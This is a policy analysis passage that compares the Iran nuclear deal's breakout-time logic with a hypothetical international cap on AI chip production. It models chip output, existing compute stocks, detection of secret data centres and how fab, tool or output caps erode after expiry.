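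France, Germany and the United Kingdom then started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, which gave the Security Council 30 days to pass a resolution keeping UN sanctions lifted. Otherwise, the sanctions would return automatically. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, but Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The Council passed no such resolution, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

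The Europeans acted when they did partly because snapback would have expired on 18 October 2025, more than five years before the limits on Iran's uranium stock. After that, restoring the sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. In September, the parties discussed transferring Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent to a third party to avoid snapback, but the United States and Europe rejected the offer, according to the Atlantic Council's *Seven things to know about the potential for resumed Iran nuclear negotiations*. Davenport reported in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* (2025) that talks stalled once the sanctions were back. If a chip agreement's penalties expired before its limits, its members would face the same pressure to act before a deadline.

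The United States had already lost the use of snapback by leaving the deal. It tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, but most of the Security Council rejected the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant.

### Five years or twenty?

The argument over duration returned in 2026, this time about a complete halt to enrichment instead of a limit on it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) covers the talks that followed in Islamabad, and its *U.S. and Iran closing in on one-page memo to end war* (2026) covers the draft that came out of them in May. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes the position Trump gave in a June interview with the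 *New York Times*. Most of the other figures are approximate because they come from unnamed officials with an interest in how the talks looked.

| 2026 | US position | Iranian position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Limits with no end date | A pause of some years | Faucon and colleagues |
| 11–12 April | At least 20 years | A "single digit" number of years | Axios |
| Early May | 20 years | 5 years | Axios |
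| Mid-June | 15 years | A shorter halt than the US wanted | Davenport |

The United States went from a permanent ban to 15 years in less than four months. Its private position may have been more flexible, because Axios' *Iran offers U.S. deal to reopen strait but postpone nuclear talks* (2026) reports that the American demand in late April was at least a decade. In May, three of Axios' sources expected the two sides to settle on at least 12 years, and one thought 15 likely. According to a June *New York Times* report, summarised in ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026), American officials also expected limits of roughly 15 years. No source reports that Iran agreed to 15 years.

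A 20-year halt would have lasted until 2046, which for most of its negotiators was not very different from a permanent ban. But it would have let Iran say that it had not given up its rights under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the sources cited in i24NEWS's *Uranium deadlock*. The April draft also tried to spare Iran embarrassment by calling the halt "voluntary". Iran offered a five-year halt, which would have expired in 2031, the same year as the JCPOA's limits on enrichment level and uranium stock. On duration alone, this added little to what Iran had accepted in 2015, although Iran would have enriched nothing in the meantime.

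Washington also wanted a term under which any Iranian violation on enrichment would lengthen the halt. Axios attributes this to a single source and gives no details, such as how much time each violation would add or who would decide that one had occurred. Such a term would make it harder for Iran to cheat in the last years of a halt and still be free of the limits on the original date. It would not address the problem the JCPOA's critics described, in which Iran obeys every rule and waits for the limits to end. It also would not deter a state that had decided to break out, since that state would already be ignoring the limits.

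What Iran could do after the halt might have mattered more than how long the halt lasted. The May draft would have let Iran resume enrichment only up to 3.67 percent, whereas the JCPOA would have allowed any level after year 15. But with enough centrifuges and a large enough stock of enriched uranium, Iran could have a very short breakout time without first enriching above 3.67 percent. Axios mentions no limit on centrifuge numbers or on the stock after the halt, and without one the new deal would have allowed the same short breakout time as the JCPOA, at a later date.

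The terms on equipment could have made a large difference to Iran's breakout time when the halt expired. The United States wanted Iran to dismantle its main nuclear sites, which Iran resisted, and the two sides discussed a ban on underground facilities. Iran would have needed years to rebuild after the halt if it had taken its centrifuge plants apart and lost the staff who knew how to run them, but it might have needed only months if it had kept working machines in storage, as it did under the JCPOA. A 12-year halt with dismantlement could therefore leave a longer breakout time at expiry than a 20-year halt without it.

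Iran's February proposal would have tied enrichment after a pause to the fuel needs of planned research reactors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. This would have given the programme a measurable purpose instead of leaving its size entirely to Iran. How much it restrained Iran would have depended on how many reactors Iran planned and how quickly it built them.

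Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June that settled none of this. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), a transcript of an official's reading, gives no length for a halt and includes no term on violations. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was during the talks. The two governments agreed to negotiate everything else about enrichment within 60 days, a deadline they can extend by mutual consent.

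Negotiators met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry said the Americans presented their nuclear positions but nobody discussed details. The ceasefire broke down in late June, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The teams still met in Doha a few days later, but the ministry suggested nuclear issues were not the focus of that round either. By late August, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), Trump had lost interest in reviving the memorandum on its original terms and preferred economic pressure.

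In September Iran offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent and send it to a third party. *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (The National, 2026) describes this as part of a plan in which Washington would first end its blockade and release frozen Iranian money, and nuclear negotiations would come only after the strait reopened. In October Qatar proposed a compromise, which *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (Mills and Adballah, 2026) describes as a seven-day schedule of daily steps by each side, with several countries as guarantors.

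Early in November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, reported that Washington would let Iran enrich to 3.67 percent under a new Qatari and Pakistani proposal. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, denied that such talks were under way, saying in Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) that the two sides were extremely far from that stage and had discussed no nuclear details. His denial fits Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters analysis in which every source describes the talks as stuck on who should move first.

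Two Western officials told Reuters that a significant portion of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. One thought Iran now had every incentive to pursue a secret programme. Iran says it will not readmit inspectors while the war continues.

On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. Trump has repeatedly said he no longer needs a deal, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Neither government was publicly discussing how long a halt to enrichment should last.

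## How is breakout time calculated for chipmaking?

As with Iran's uranium, breakout time for chips depends on the quantity needed, the existing stock and the rate of production. But running centrifuges add to a stock of enriched uranium every day, while a wafer that enters a fab today won't become a working chip in a data centre for several months. The formula therefore starts with a delay:

Breakout time = delay + (target − usable stock) ÷ monthly output

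The delay is the time the state needs to switch a fab to AI chips and then to make, package and install the first of them. The target is the number of chips it wants. The usable stock is the number of chips it could seize and put to work on the first day. If that stock is at least as large as the target, the state doesn't have to make any chips, so the delay isn't counted either.

For example, an imaginary state starts 1,000 wafers a month and gets 40 good AI chips from each, every one as fast as an H100. It wants one million chips, has no usable stock and faces a delay of five months. At 40,000 chips a month, it needs 25 months of production, which with the delay gives a breakout time of 30 months. If it already had 500,000 usable chips, it would need only 12.5 months of production, and breakout would take 17.5 months.

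### Chips per wafer and months in production

The number of good chips on a wafer depends on the size of the chip and on the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts yields for advanced processors at 50 to 85 percent, with larger processors failing more often. Mature packaging processes ruin another 1 to 5 percent. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer, so a fab would get 29 to 50 good chips per wafer. The figure of 40 used in the illustration is near the middle of that range.

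Industry totals give a slightly lower number, a little over 30 H100-equivalents per wafer. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers available for chips sold in 2025, or roughly 400,000 wafers. They sold nearly 13 million H100-equivalents from those wafers. The true number per wafer is probably higher, because some of the wafers went into chips that the companies had not yet sold.

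The computing power from each wafer also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's B200 joins two large processors in one package, so a wafer yields about half as many B200s as H100s. But Epoch AI counts each B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a wafer of B200s provides about a quarter more computing power than a wafer of H100s.

The delay between starting the first wafers and shipping the first chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer takes about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) to become a chip ready for sale. This excludes time in the fab. If that takes three months, the first chips ship more than five months after the first wafers start. Epoch AI separately gives a shorter estimate, in which the processors are made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship.

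The buyer then has to install the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Together these figures suggest a delay of four and a half to nine months for a fab that already makes AI chips. Five months is therefore fairly fast, and a fab that had been making phone chips would need longer.

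A state whose factories were already making AI chips under a cap would have unfinished chips at every stage of production, and could complete those before its first new wafers were ready. In January 2026, Nvidia alone held $8.8 billion worth of unfinished products, valued at cost, and the same amount of finished ones.

### Memory and packaging can hold back output

Every AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so a state's monthly output is the smallest of three numbers: how many processors it can make, how many chips it can supply with memory and how many chips it can package.

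In 2025, memory and packaging were scarcer than processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12 percent of its advanced wafers. Companies that make phone and computer chips used most of the remaining wafers. A government that seized all the advanced fabs could increase its production of AI processors several times over, but it could not package the additional processors or supply them with memory.

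The input in short supply can change within months. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but 83 percent in the second, because TSMC was expanding quickly. Its packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Memory became scarcer over the same period, partly because newer chips use more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its later B300 has 288.

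In the illustration, the state would need to package 40,000 chips a month. Dividing 2025 sales by the packaging capacity used gives about 24 H100-equivalents per packaging wafer, so the state would need about 1,700 packaging wafers a month. If it had only 500, it could package only 12,000 chips a month and would have to store the remaining processors unused, so its breakout time would rise from 30 months to 88.

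Memory could be an even tighter limit for a state with no high-bandwidth memory factory. One million H100s need 80 million gigabytes. If the state had stockpiled 8 million gigabytes before breaking out, it could finish 100,000 chips. It would then have to find a new supplier, build a memory factory or redesign its chips to use slower memory.

### Which input matters most?

Each row below changes one input of the illustration and keeps the others the same.

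| Input changed | New value | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 30 months |
| Good chips per wafer | 50 or 30 | 25 or 38 months |
| Delay | 4.5 or 9 months | 29.5 or 34 months |
| Packaging or memory | Enough for half the chips | 55 months |
| Wafer starts per month | 10,000 or 500 | 7.5 or 55 months |
| Target | 100,000 or 5 million chips | 7.5 or 130 months |
| Usable stock | 500,000 or 1 million chips | 17.5 months or almost none |

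Breakout time depends most on the target and the usable stock, because each can plausibly vary by a factor of ten or more. Negotiators would have to choose the target and locate the stock. Yield and production time affect breakout time the least, although they have the best evidence.

The delay makes up a larger share of breakout time as a state's industry grows. The four large designers used about 33,000 advanced wafers a month for the chips they sold in 2025. A state with that much capacity, and enough memory and packaging to match, could make one million chips in about three weeks, so nearly all of its breakout time would be the five-month delay. Doubling its capacity would save only 11 or 12 days. For the state that starts 1,000 wafers a month, doubling capacity would save more than a year. A limit on fabs therefore lengthens breakout time most where the industry is still small.

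### How many AI chips already exist?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Data centres were probably running the equivalent of 16 million if chips were installed three months after sale, or 12 million if it took six months. Cumulative sales had tripled in a year, which implies that companies sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 1.1 million a month. At that rate, the world's factories make enough chips to reach the illustration's target in under four weeks.

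Epoch AI calculates that sales have grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If the stock tripled again in 2026, it would reach about 60 million by the end of the year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top arithmetic speed by that of an H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss are almost certainly H100-equivalents too, because their figure for China matches the data only in that unit.

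An inspector would want to know who owns these chips and where they are, and ownership is much better documented. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific non-Chinese companies, and they attribute another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But the facilities researchers have located hold only about 15 percent of the total. That search covered only large sites and used only public information, so governments could surely find more.

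Even the smaller gap is large, because one million missing H100-equivalents would be enough to reach the illustration's target without making any new chips. The totals also leave out unsold chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China.

### When the stock is larger than the target

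Several companies already use more than a million H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. A government that took over the chips used by any one of these companies could pass the target at once, provided enough of them were on its territory. Removing the existing users and loading its own software would probably take days or weeks. Even a chipmaking cap of zero would not slow the government down.

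The United States is the clearest case. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents. American companies also build data centres abroad, and nobody has published a full count by country. But even if only a third of this hardware were in the United States, the government could reach the target more than four times over.

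China would also nominally have enough computing power. Its companies own about 1.12 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips, and Epoch AI thinks most of the chips they own are probably in China. But this computing power is spread over roughly three million weaker chips. About half are Nvidia H20s, which have only 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, and most of the others are Huawei Ascends. Linking three million slow chips for one training run would be much harder than linking one million fast ones, so the stock usable for a single run is probably well below 1.12 million H100-equivalents.

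A higher target would give the two countries very different breakout times. If the target were five million H100-equivalents, China would have to make another 3.9 million, while the United States might already have enough. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei sold chips equal to about 44,000 H100s a month for most of 2025, which is close to the output in the illustration. At that rate, and with a five-month delay, China would need nearly eight years. Huawei's output has probably changed since 2025, so this calculation is useful for comparing the two countries but not as a forecast.

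An agreement could make existing chips less usable without destroying them. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include hardware kill switches. If a state could not get around the switches, chips inside its borders would no longer count towards its usable stock. Monitored data centres, as in MIRI's draft, would not have this effect on their own, because inspectors would know almost immediately that a government had seized the building, but the chips inside would still work.

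### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The estimates for Iran all used the same end point, roughly 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Because of this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, proposing to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

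These limits imply very different targets. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A state that wanted to finish a run in 100 days would need about 300 H100s to reach the lower limit and about 300,000 to reach the higher one. With 40 good chips per wafer, it could get the first 300 from eight wafers. Building superintelligence might take vastly more computing power than breaking a treaty's training limit, or might not be possible with current methods at all. A breakout time for chips is therefore meaningless without a stated target, and the right target would fall over time as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

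Chips also differ from the uranium in a bomb because they can be used again and again for years, so a state with a tenth of the chips could in principle do the same calculation in ten times as long. In this respect AI chips are like centrifuges, and the trained model is like the enriched uranium. The formula covers only the time until the chips are installed. It leaves out the training run, just as the one-bomb estimates for Iran left out the work of making a weapon. However, a state can start training on its first chips while its fabs are still making the rest.

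A partial breakout is also never harmless. Half a million AI chips are very useful even if the government wanted more, whereas half the uranium needed for a bomb isn't enough to build one. In the illustration, if other states stopped production after 20 months, the government would already have 600,000 chips. A response would have to include seizing or disabling them.

Enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, but chips wear out and become outdated. Epoch AI ignores this loss in its totals because the stock of chips is growing much faster than old chips are failing. Under a strict production limit, the loss would start to matter. If each chip lasted five years, a state making 40,000 a month could never have more than 2.4 million in service, because the oldest would then fail as fast as new ones arrived. The formula would give that state a breakout time of 130 months for a target of five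 million chips, even though it could never reach that target.

If every fab had stopped making chips at the start of 2026, the existing stock would shrink only slowly through ageing. Companies bought about two-thirds of it in 2025, so if those chips lasted five years, most would still be working in 2030.

The existing stock would also be much harder to remove than Iran's uranium. Iran had few civilian uses for the uranium it gave up, while AI chips run widely used products. OpenAI's alone have around a billion users. A 97 percent cut, as in the JCPOA, would leave about 600,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The formula is still useful for comparing sets of limits, but a chip agreement could not rely on limiting production alone.

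### From breakout time to breakout margin

The breakout margin also depends on how long detection and response take. Nobody has published a good estimate of either period for AI chips, and the time to detection would depend heavily on how the state broke out.

If a government expelled inspectors from its fabs, the breakout would be detected within days, but a secret breakout would take longer to find. The state would need data centres to run its chips, and one million H100s draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hides them, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. They rely on a single small study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that. If a state tries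 to hide its data centres, they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The state could also divide its chips among many smaller buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might be networked to carry out a large training run. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. A million chips would fill 200 such sites. Each would be hard to spot, but the state would have to keep all 200 secret, since inspectors who found one would probably search for the others.

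Nuclear inspections offer some evidence on how well detection might work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. An earlier system, which focused on sites that governments declared, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. In every known case, the state gave up its programme or others discovered it before it had a weapon. This is encouraging, but those programmes took years, which gave inspectors and spies time to make up for early mistakes. They would not have that time if a state had a large stock of chips.

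Response time is even harder to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Sanctions might take a long time to affect a fab that already had its machines and materials. Military action could be faster, though governments might spend months deciding on it.

Suppose that detection takes one month to a year, and that an effective response then takes two months to a year. These assumptions show how much the margin depends on the existing stock.

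| Usable stock in the illustration | Breakout time | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 6 to 27 months |
| 500,000 chips | 17.5 months | −6.5 to 14.5 months |
| 1 million chips or more | Almost none | About −24 to −3 months |

If a state breaking the agreement had no usable stock of chips, other states could respond in time even if they were slow to detect the breach and slow to act. If it had half a million chips, they would have to be reasonably quick. If it had a million, they would be too late even on the fastest assumptions, and tighter limits on the fabs could not change that.

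## How fast would breakout time fall once a cap on fabs expires?

The imaginary state that starts 1,000 wafers a month has a breakout time of 30 months: a five-month delay and 25 months of production. If a cap expired and the state expanded to 10,000 wafers a month, production would take 2.5 months, but the delay would still be five. Breakout time would therefore fall to 7.5 months, a quarter of what it was, although capacity grew tenfold.

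Each doubling of the state's chip output shortens its breakout time by less than the one before. The first cuts it by 12.5 months, the second by about six and the third by about three. Breakout time cannot fall below five months, however many fabs the state builds, unless it already has chips it can seize.

Other governments therefore lose the most time at the start of an expansion. If they needed a year to detect a breakout and another to stop it, they would be too late once the state had raised its output by about a third. At 10,000 wafers a month, they would have 4.5 months to spare if detection took one month and the response took two, but they would be 16.5 months late if each took a year.

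With that many fabs, the state might wait longer for its data centres than for its chips. It would need a site of about a gigawatt, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives 12 months as the fastest planned build time for one that size, although one developer finished a frontier data centre in about four months. A state that started building only after it decided to break out could therefore need a year, even with plenty of chips. But a cap on fabs would not stop it from building the data centres beforehand.

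### How long do fabs and machines take?

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes the time needed for permits, as well as expansions of existing fabs, which are probably quicker. Semiconductor Digest reports figures for the United States and Europe from the fab builder Exyte that include permits and design.

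| Region | Construction to first production, 1990–2020 | The same, 2010–2020 | Exyte's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | — | — |
| South Korea | 20 months | — | — |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 21 months | About 20 months (one very large fab) |
| Europe and the Middle East | 23 months | — | 34 months (Europe) |
| China | 23 months | 22 months | — |
| Americas | 24 months | 30 months (US) | 38 months (US) |
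| South-East Asia | 26 months | — | — |

American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while construction in China became slightly faster. Size does not seem to explain the difference. The 32 largest fabs in China, each with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, less than the Chinese average for fabs of all sizes. However, foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the advanced fabs in China, so a Chinese company working alone might take longer.

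A large fab holds about 2,000 machines, and EUV machines are currently the hardest to get. In October 2026, ASML said it would not be able to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Sterling and Vifflin, *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028*, 2026). Niederste-Berg reports in *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* that a customer ordering a new EUV machine could not get one until 2029, a wait of more than two years.

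ASML is trying to shorten the wait for EUV machines. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML had planned to be able to make 110 a year by 2028 and may now add about a dozen more. The first part of its new site in Eindhoven should open in 2029. Even then, the world's chipmakers would share around 120 machines a year.

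The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to move machines into its new Shanghai fab in the second half of 2026 and to reach volume production in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). That suggests it takes between a few months and a year and a half to install and tune the machines once they arrive, though this is a company's schedule for memory chips and not a record of what happened at a fab for AI processors.

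### The fall in breakout time, year by year

The table below applies these times to the imaginary state. In every row, the state expands from 1,000 to 10,000 wafers a month and has no chips it can seize. It does nothing to prepare, so it applies for permits and orders machines only on the day the limit expires. The machines arrive two years later and take a year to reach full production. A new American fab produces its first wafers after 38 months and also takes a year to reach full production. The three months for restarting idle lines is an assumption, since no chipmaker has had to do this under a treaty.

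| Breakout time in months | On expiry | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap, with idle lines | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Tool cap | 30 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Construction ban, Taiwan | 30 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Construction ban, United States | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 8 | 7.5 |

A state under an output cap has a short breakout time even before the cap expires. If it abandoned the agreement, it would restart its idle lines and have a million chips in about ten months. Expiry hardly changes this, though it allows the state to run all its lines lawfully. At 400,000 chips a month, the state would then have a million new chips within 2.5 months of reaching full output. An output cap can therefore keep the stock of chips small while it lasts, but it does little to lengthen breakout time if the state has been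 allowed to build the fabs.

A tool cap works better because the state doesn't have the machines, and foreign suppliers would presumably refuse to sell them to a government that had just broken out. Once the cap expires, the suppliers can lawfully sell it the machines. The state can then wait until the machines are running before it breaks any promise.

The rows for a tool cap and for a Taiwanese construction ban are identical because ASML takes longer to deliver machines than Taiwan takes to build a fab. A construction ban takes the longest to undo only where building is slow, as in the United States, or where machines are easy to get. If ASML could deliver in six months, the tool cap would lose its effect after a year and a half, and the Taiwanese ban would lose its effect late in the third year.

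ASML's waiting list in 2026 is a poor guide to how long a state would wait for tools after a cap expires. A strict tool cap would leave ASML with few orders for years, and the company would probably close production lines and lose suppliers. If the cap then ended for every member on the same day, they would all order at once from a smaller company. The wait could be much longer than two years, unless ASML's customers or a government had paid it to keep its capacity.

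### Preparation before the end date

The table assumes the state waits until the end date to act, but a company that expected a limit to expire would start earlier. Much of the necessary work would be lawful under each kind of cap.

Under a tool cap, a company could still put up the building. VerWey puts the cost of the building at 20 to 40 percent of the investment in a new fab, so a government could pay for this cheaper part in advance and leave it empty. The company could also order machines for delivery just after expiry, unless the agreement prohibited orders as well as installations. Early orders would not look suspicious, because ASML's customers were already trying in 2026 to place orders for 2029 and 2030, as Sterling and Vifflin report. ASML also demands large down payments, which would make early orders expensive but would not stop a determined government.

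If the cap ended after year 10 and the waiting list for chipmaking machines was two years long, the company would place its orders at the end of year 8. Iran could have begun expanding its centrifuge factories at the same point in the JCPOA. The chipmaking machines would arrive at the start of year 11, and six months later perhaps half of them would be working. By then, the state's breakout time would have fallen from 30 months to about 9.5, and by the end of year 11 it would be 7.5. If the company had waited until the cap ended to order, breakout time would have stayed at 30 months until the machines arrived at the end of year 12.

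Preparation would help less under a construction ban. An American company could buy the land, finish the design, obtain the permits and order the machines during the ban. VerWey's average for recent American fabs suggests the company would then need about 30 months to produce its first wafers, instead of 38. Three years after expiry, breakout time would be about ten months, but it would still be 30 months without preparation.

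An output cap has a loophole if it counts only finished chips. A company could fill its production lines about five months before the cap expires and finish the chips just afterwards. It could also store unpackaged processors, which would not count towards the cap. In a breakout, the state would only need to attach the memory and install them.

Companies could train staff under any of the three limits, and experienced staff can matter a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC became a global competitor largely because of Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him. A government could keep a similar team together on a small pilot line for ten years, then use the team to start a much larger fab.

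Better processes and machines would shorten breakout time even before the cap expired. If engineers doubled the computing power they got from each wafer, the state's breakout time would fall from 30 months to 17.5 without any new machines. The same improvement after a tenfold expansion would save little more than a month. Upgrades that let old machines process more wafers would have a similar effect, and a tool cap that counted machines would not limit them. ASML sells such upgrades, and Tom's Hardware reports that strong demand for them pushed ASML's service revenue about €400 million above forecast in the third quarter of 2026.

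Preparation is expensive, and a company would be unwise to pay for it if it expected governments to renew the cap. A fixed end date makes the investment safer. Companies that had already put up empty buildings and placed advance orders would also lose money if the cap were renewed, so they would probably lobby against renewal.

### How the target falls while the cap holds

A cap that never expired would still lose some of its effect as better training methods reduced the number of chips the state needed. If that number fell to a third after a year, from one million to about 333,000, the state's breakout time would be about 13 months, even with the same fabs.

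A threefold improvement per year is at the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a target of one million chips would fall to about 111,000 at the slowest rate and to fewer than 300 at the fastest.

These estimates cover years when companies could hire freely and run experiments on a rapidly growing stock of chips. Progress would probably slow under an agreement that limited chips, and would slow further if the agreement also restricted research, as MIRI's draft would, but nobody knows by how much. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months, though he concedes that these would be hard to enforce and verify. He also considers algorithmic progress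 almost impossible to reverse. Extending the cap in year 10 could therefore keep fabs from growing, but could not erase knowledge of better training methods discovered by then.

A falling target would also make cheating easier. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a secret fab would become feasible if a violation required few enough or simple enough chips. They think hidden data centres would become a problem sooner, because for any given target the data centre would be smaller and harder to find than the fab. If developers learned to train models across many small sites, a state could also use chips that were previously too scattered to count towards its stock.

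### How the lawful stock grows

The capped fabs would also keep making 40,000 chips a month, or 480,000 a year. If the state could seize all of these chips, each month of lawful production would shorten its breakout time by a month. After about 25 months, it would have its full target of one million.

The table shows how these two kinds of erosion would work, separately and together. Output stays at 40,000 chips a month throughout, and the stock starts at zero.

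| Breakout time in months | Target falls by two-thirds a year | Stock grows by 480,000 a year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the cap begins | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After 6 months | 19 | 24 | 13 |
| After 1 year | 13 | 18 | Almost none |
| After 2 years | 8 | 6 | Almost none |
| After 3 years | 6 | Almost none | Almost none |

If the stock grows while the target falls, the two meet after about ten months. If the target fell by a factor of 60 a year, they would meet in less than five months. The time could be shorter in practice, because governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips before it began, as Barnett warns.

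A lower cap would help, but it would have to be very low. If chips lasted five years, the state would have to make fewer than 200,000 a year to keep its stock permanently below one million. That limit would also have to fall as the target fell.

In this example, the end date in year 10 would make no difference to breakout time, because the state would have had all the chips it needed for years. Expiry matters only if the agreement has kept existing chips out of the state's reach, for example with kill switches, and has slowed algorithmic progress. Without those measures, negotiators would gain almost nothing from a later end date for the fab cap.

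### China's own machines

All these build-up times depend on where a state can get its machines. China cannot buy EUV machines. The United States persuaded the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out of China since. If those controls outlasted a tool cap, China would have to expand with older machines it could still import or with machines it made itself.

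China makes its best chips with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an earlier generation that passes light through water to print finer details. SMIC uses ASML's version to print each layer in several steps, which lets it make chips in the "7-nanometre" class that TSMC reached in 2018. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all types between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

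China has little spare capacity for an immediate breakout. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC, China's only 7-nanometre-class contract manufacturer, used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of manufacturing capacity a more immediate problem for Chinese AI chips than their design. An output cap imposed now would therefore leave few idle lines in China, unless the government later paid for them.

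High-bandwidth memory is the other constraint. No Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware, and the United States bars the three foreign producers from selling it to China. CXMT is reportedly making early trial batches. It already runs three fabs for ordinary memory, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, and its new plants could take the total past 600,000. CXMT will have plenty of chips for high-bandwidth memory if it masters the stacking process.

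China nevertheless makes a substantial number of AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the research firm IDC cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That is about 95,000 a month, more than twice the output of the imaginary state, although most Huawei chips are slower than an H100.

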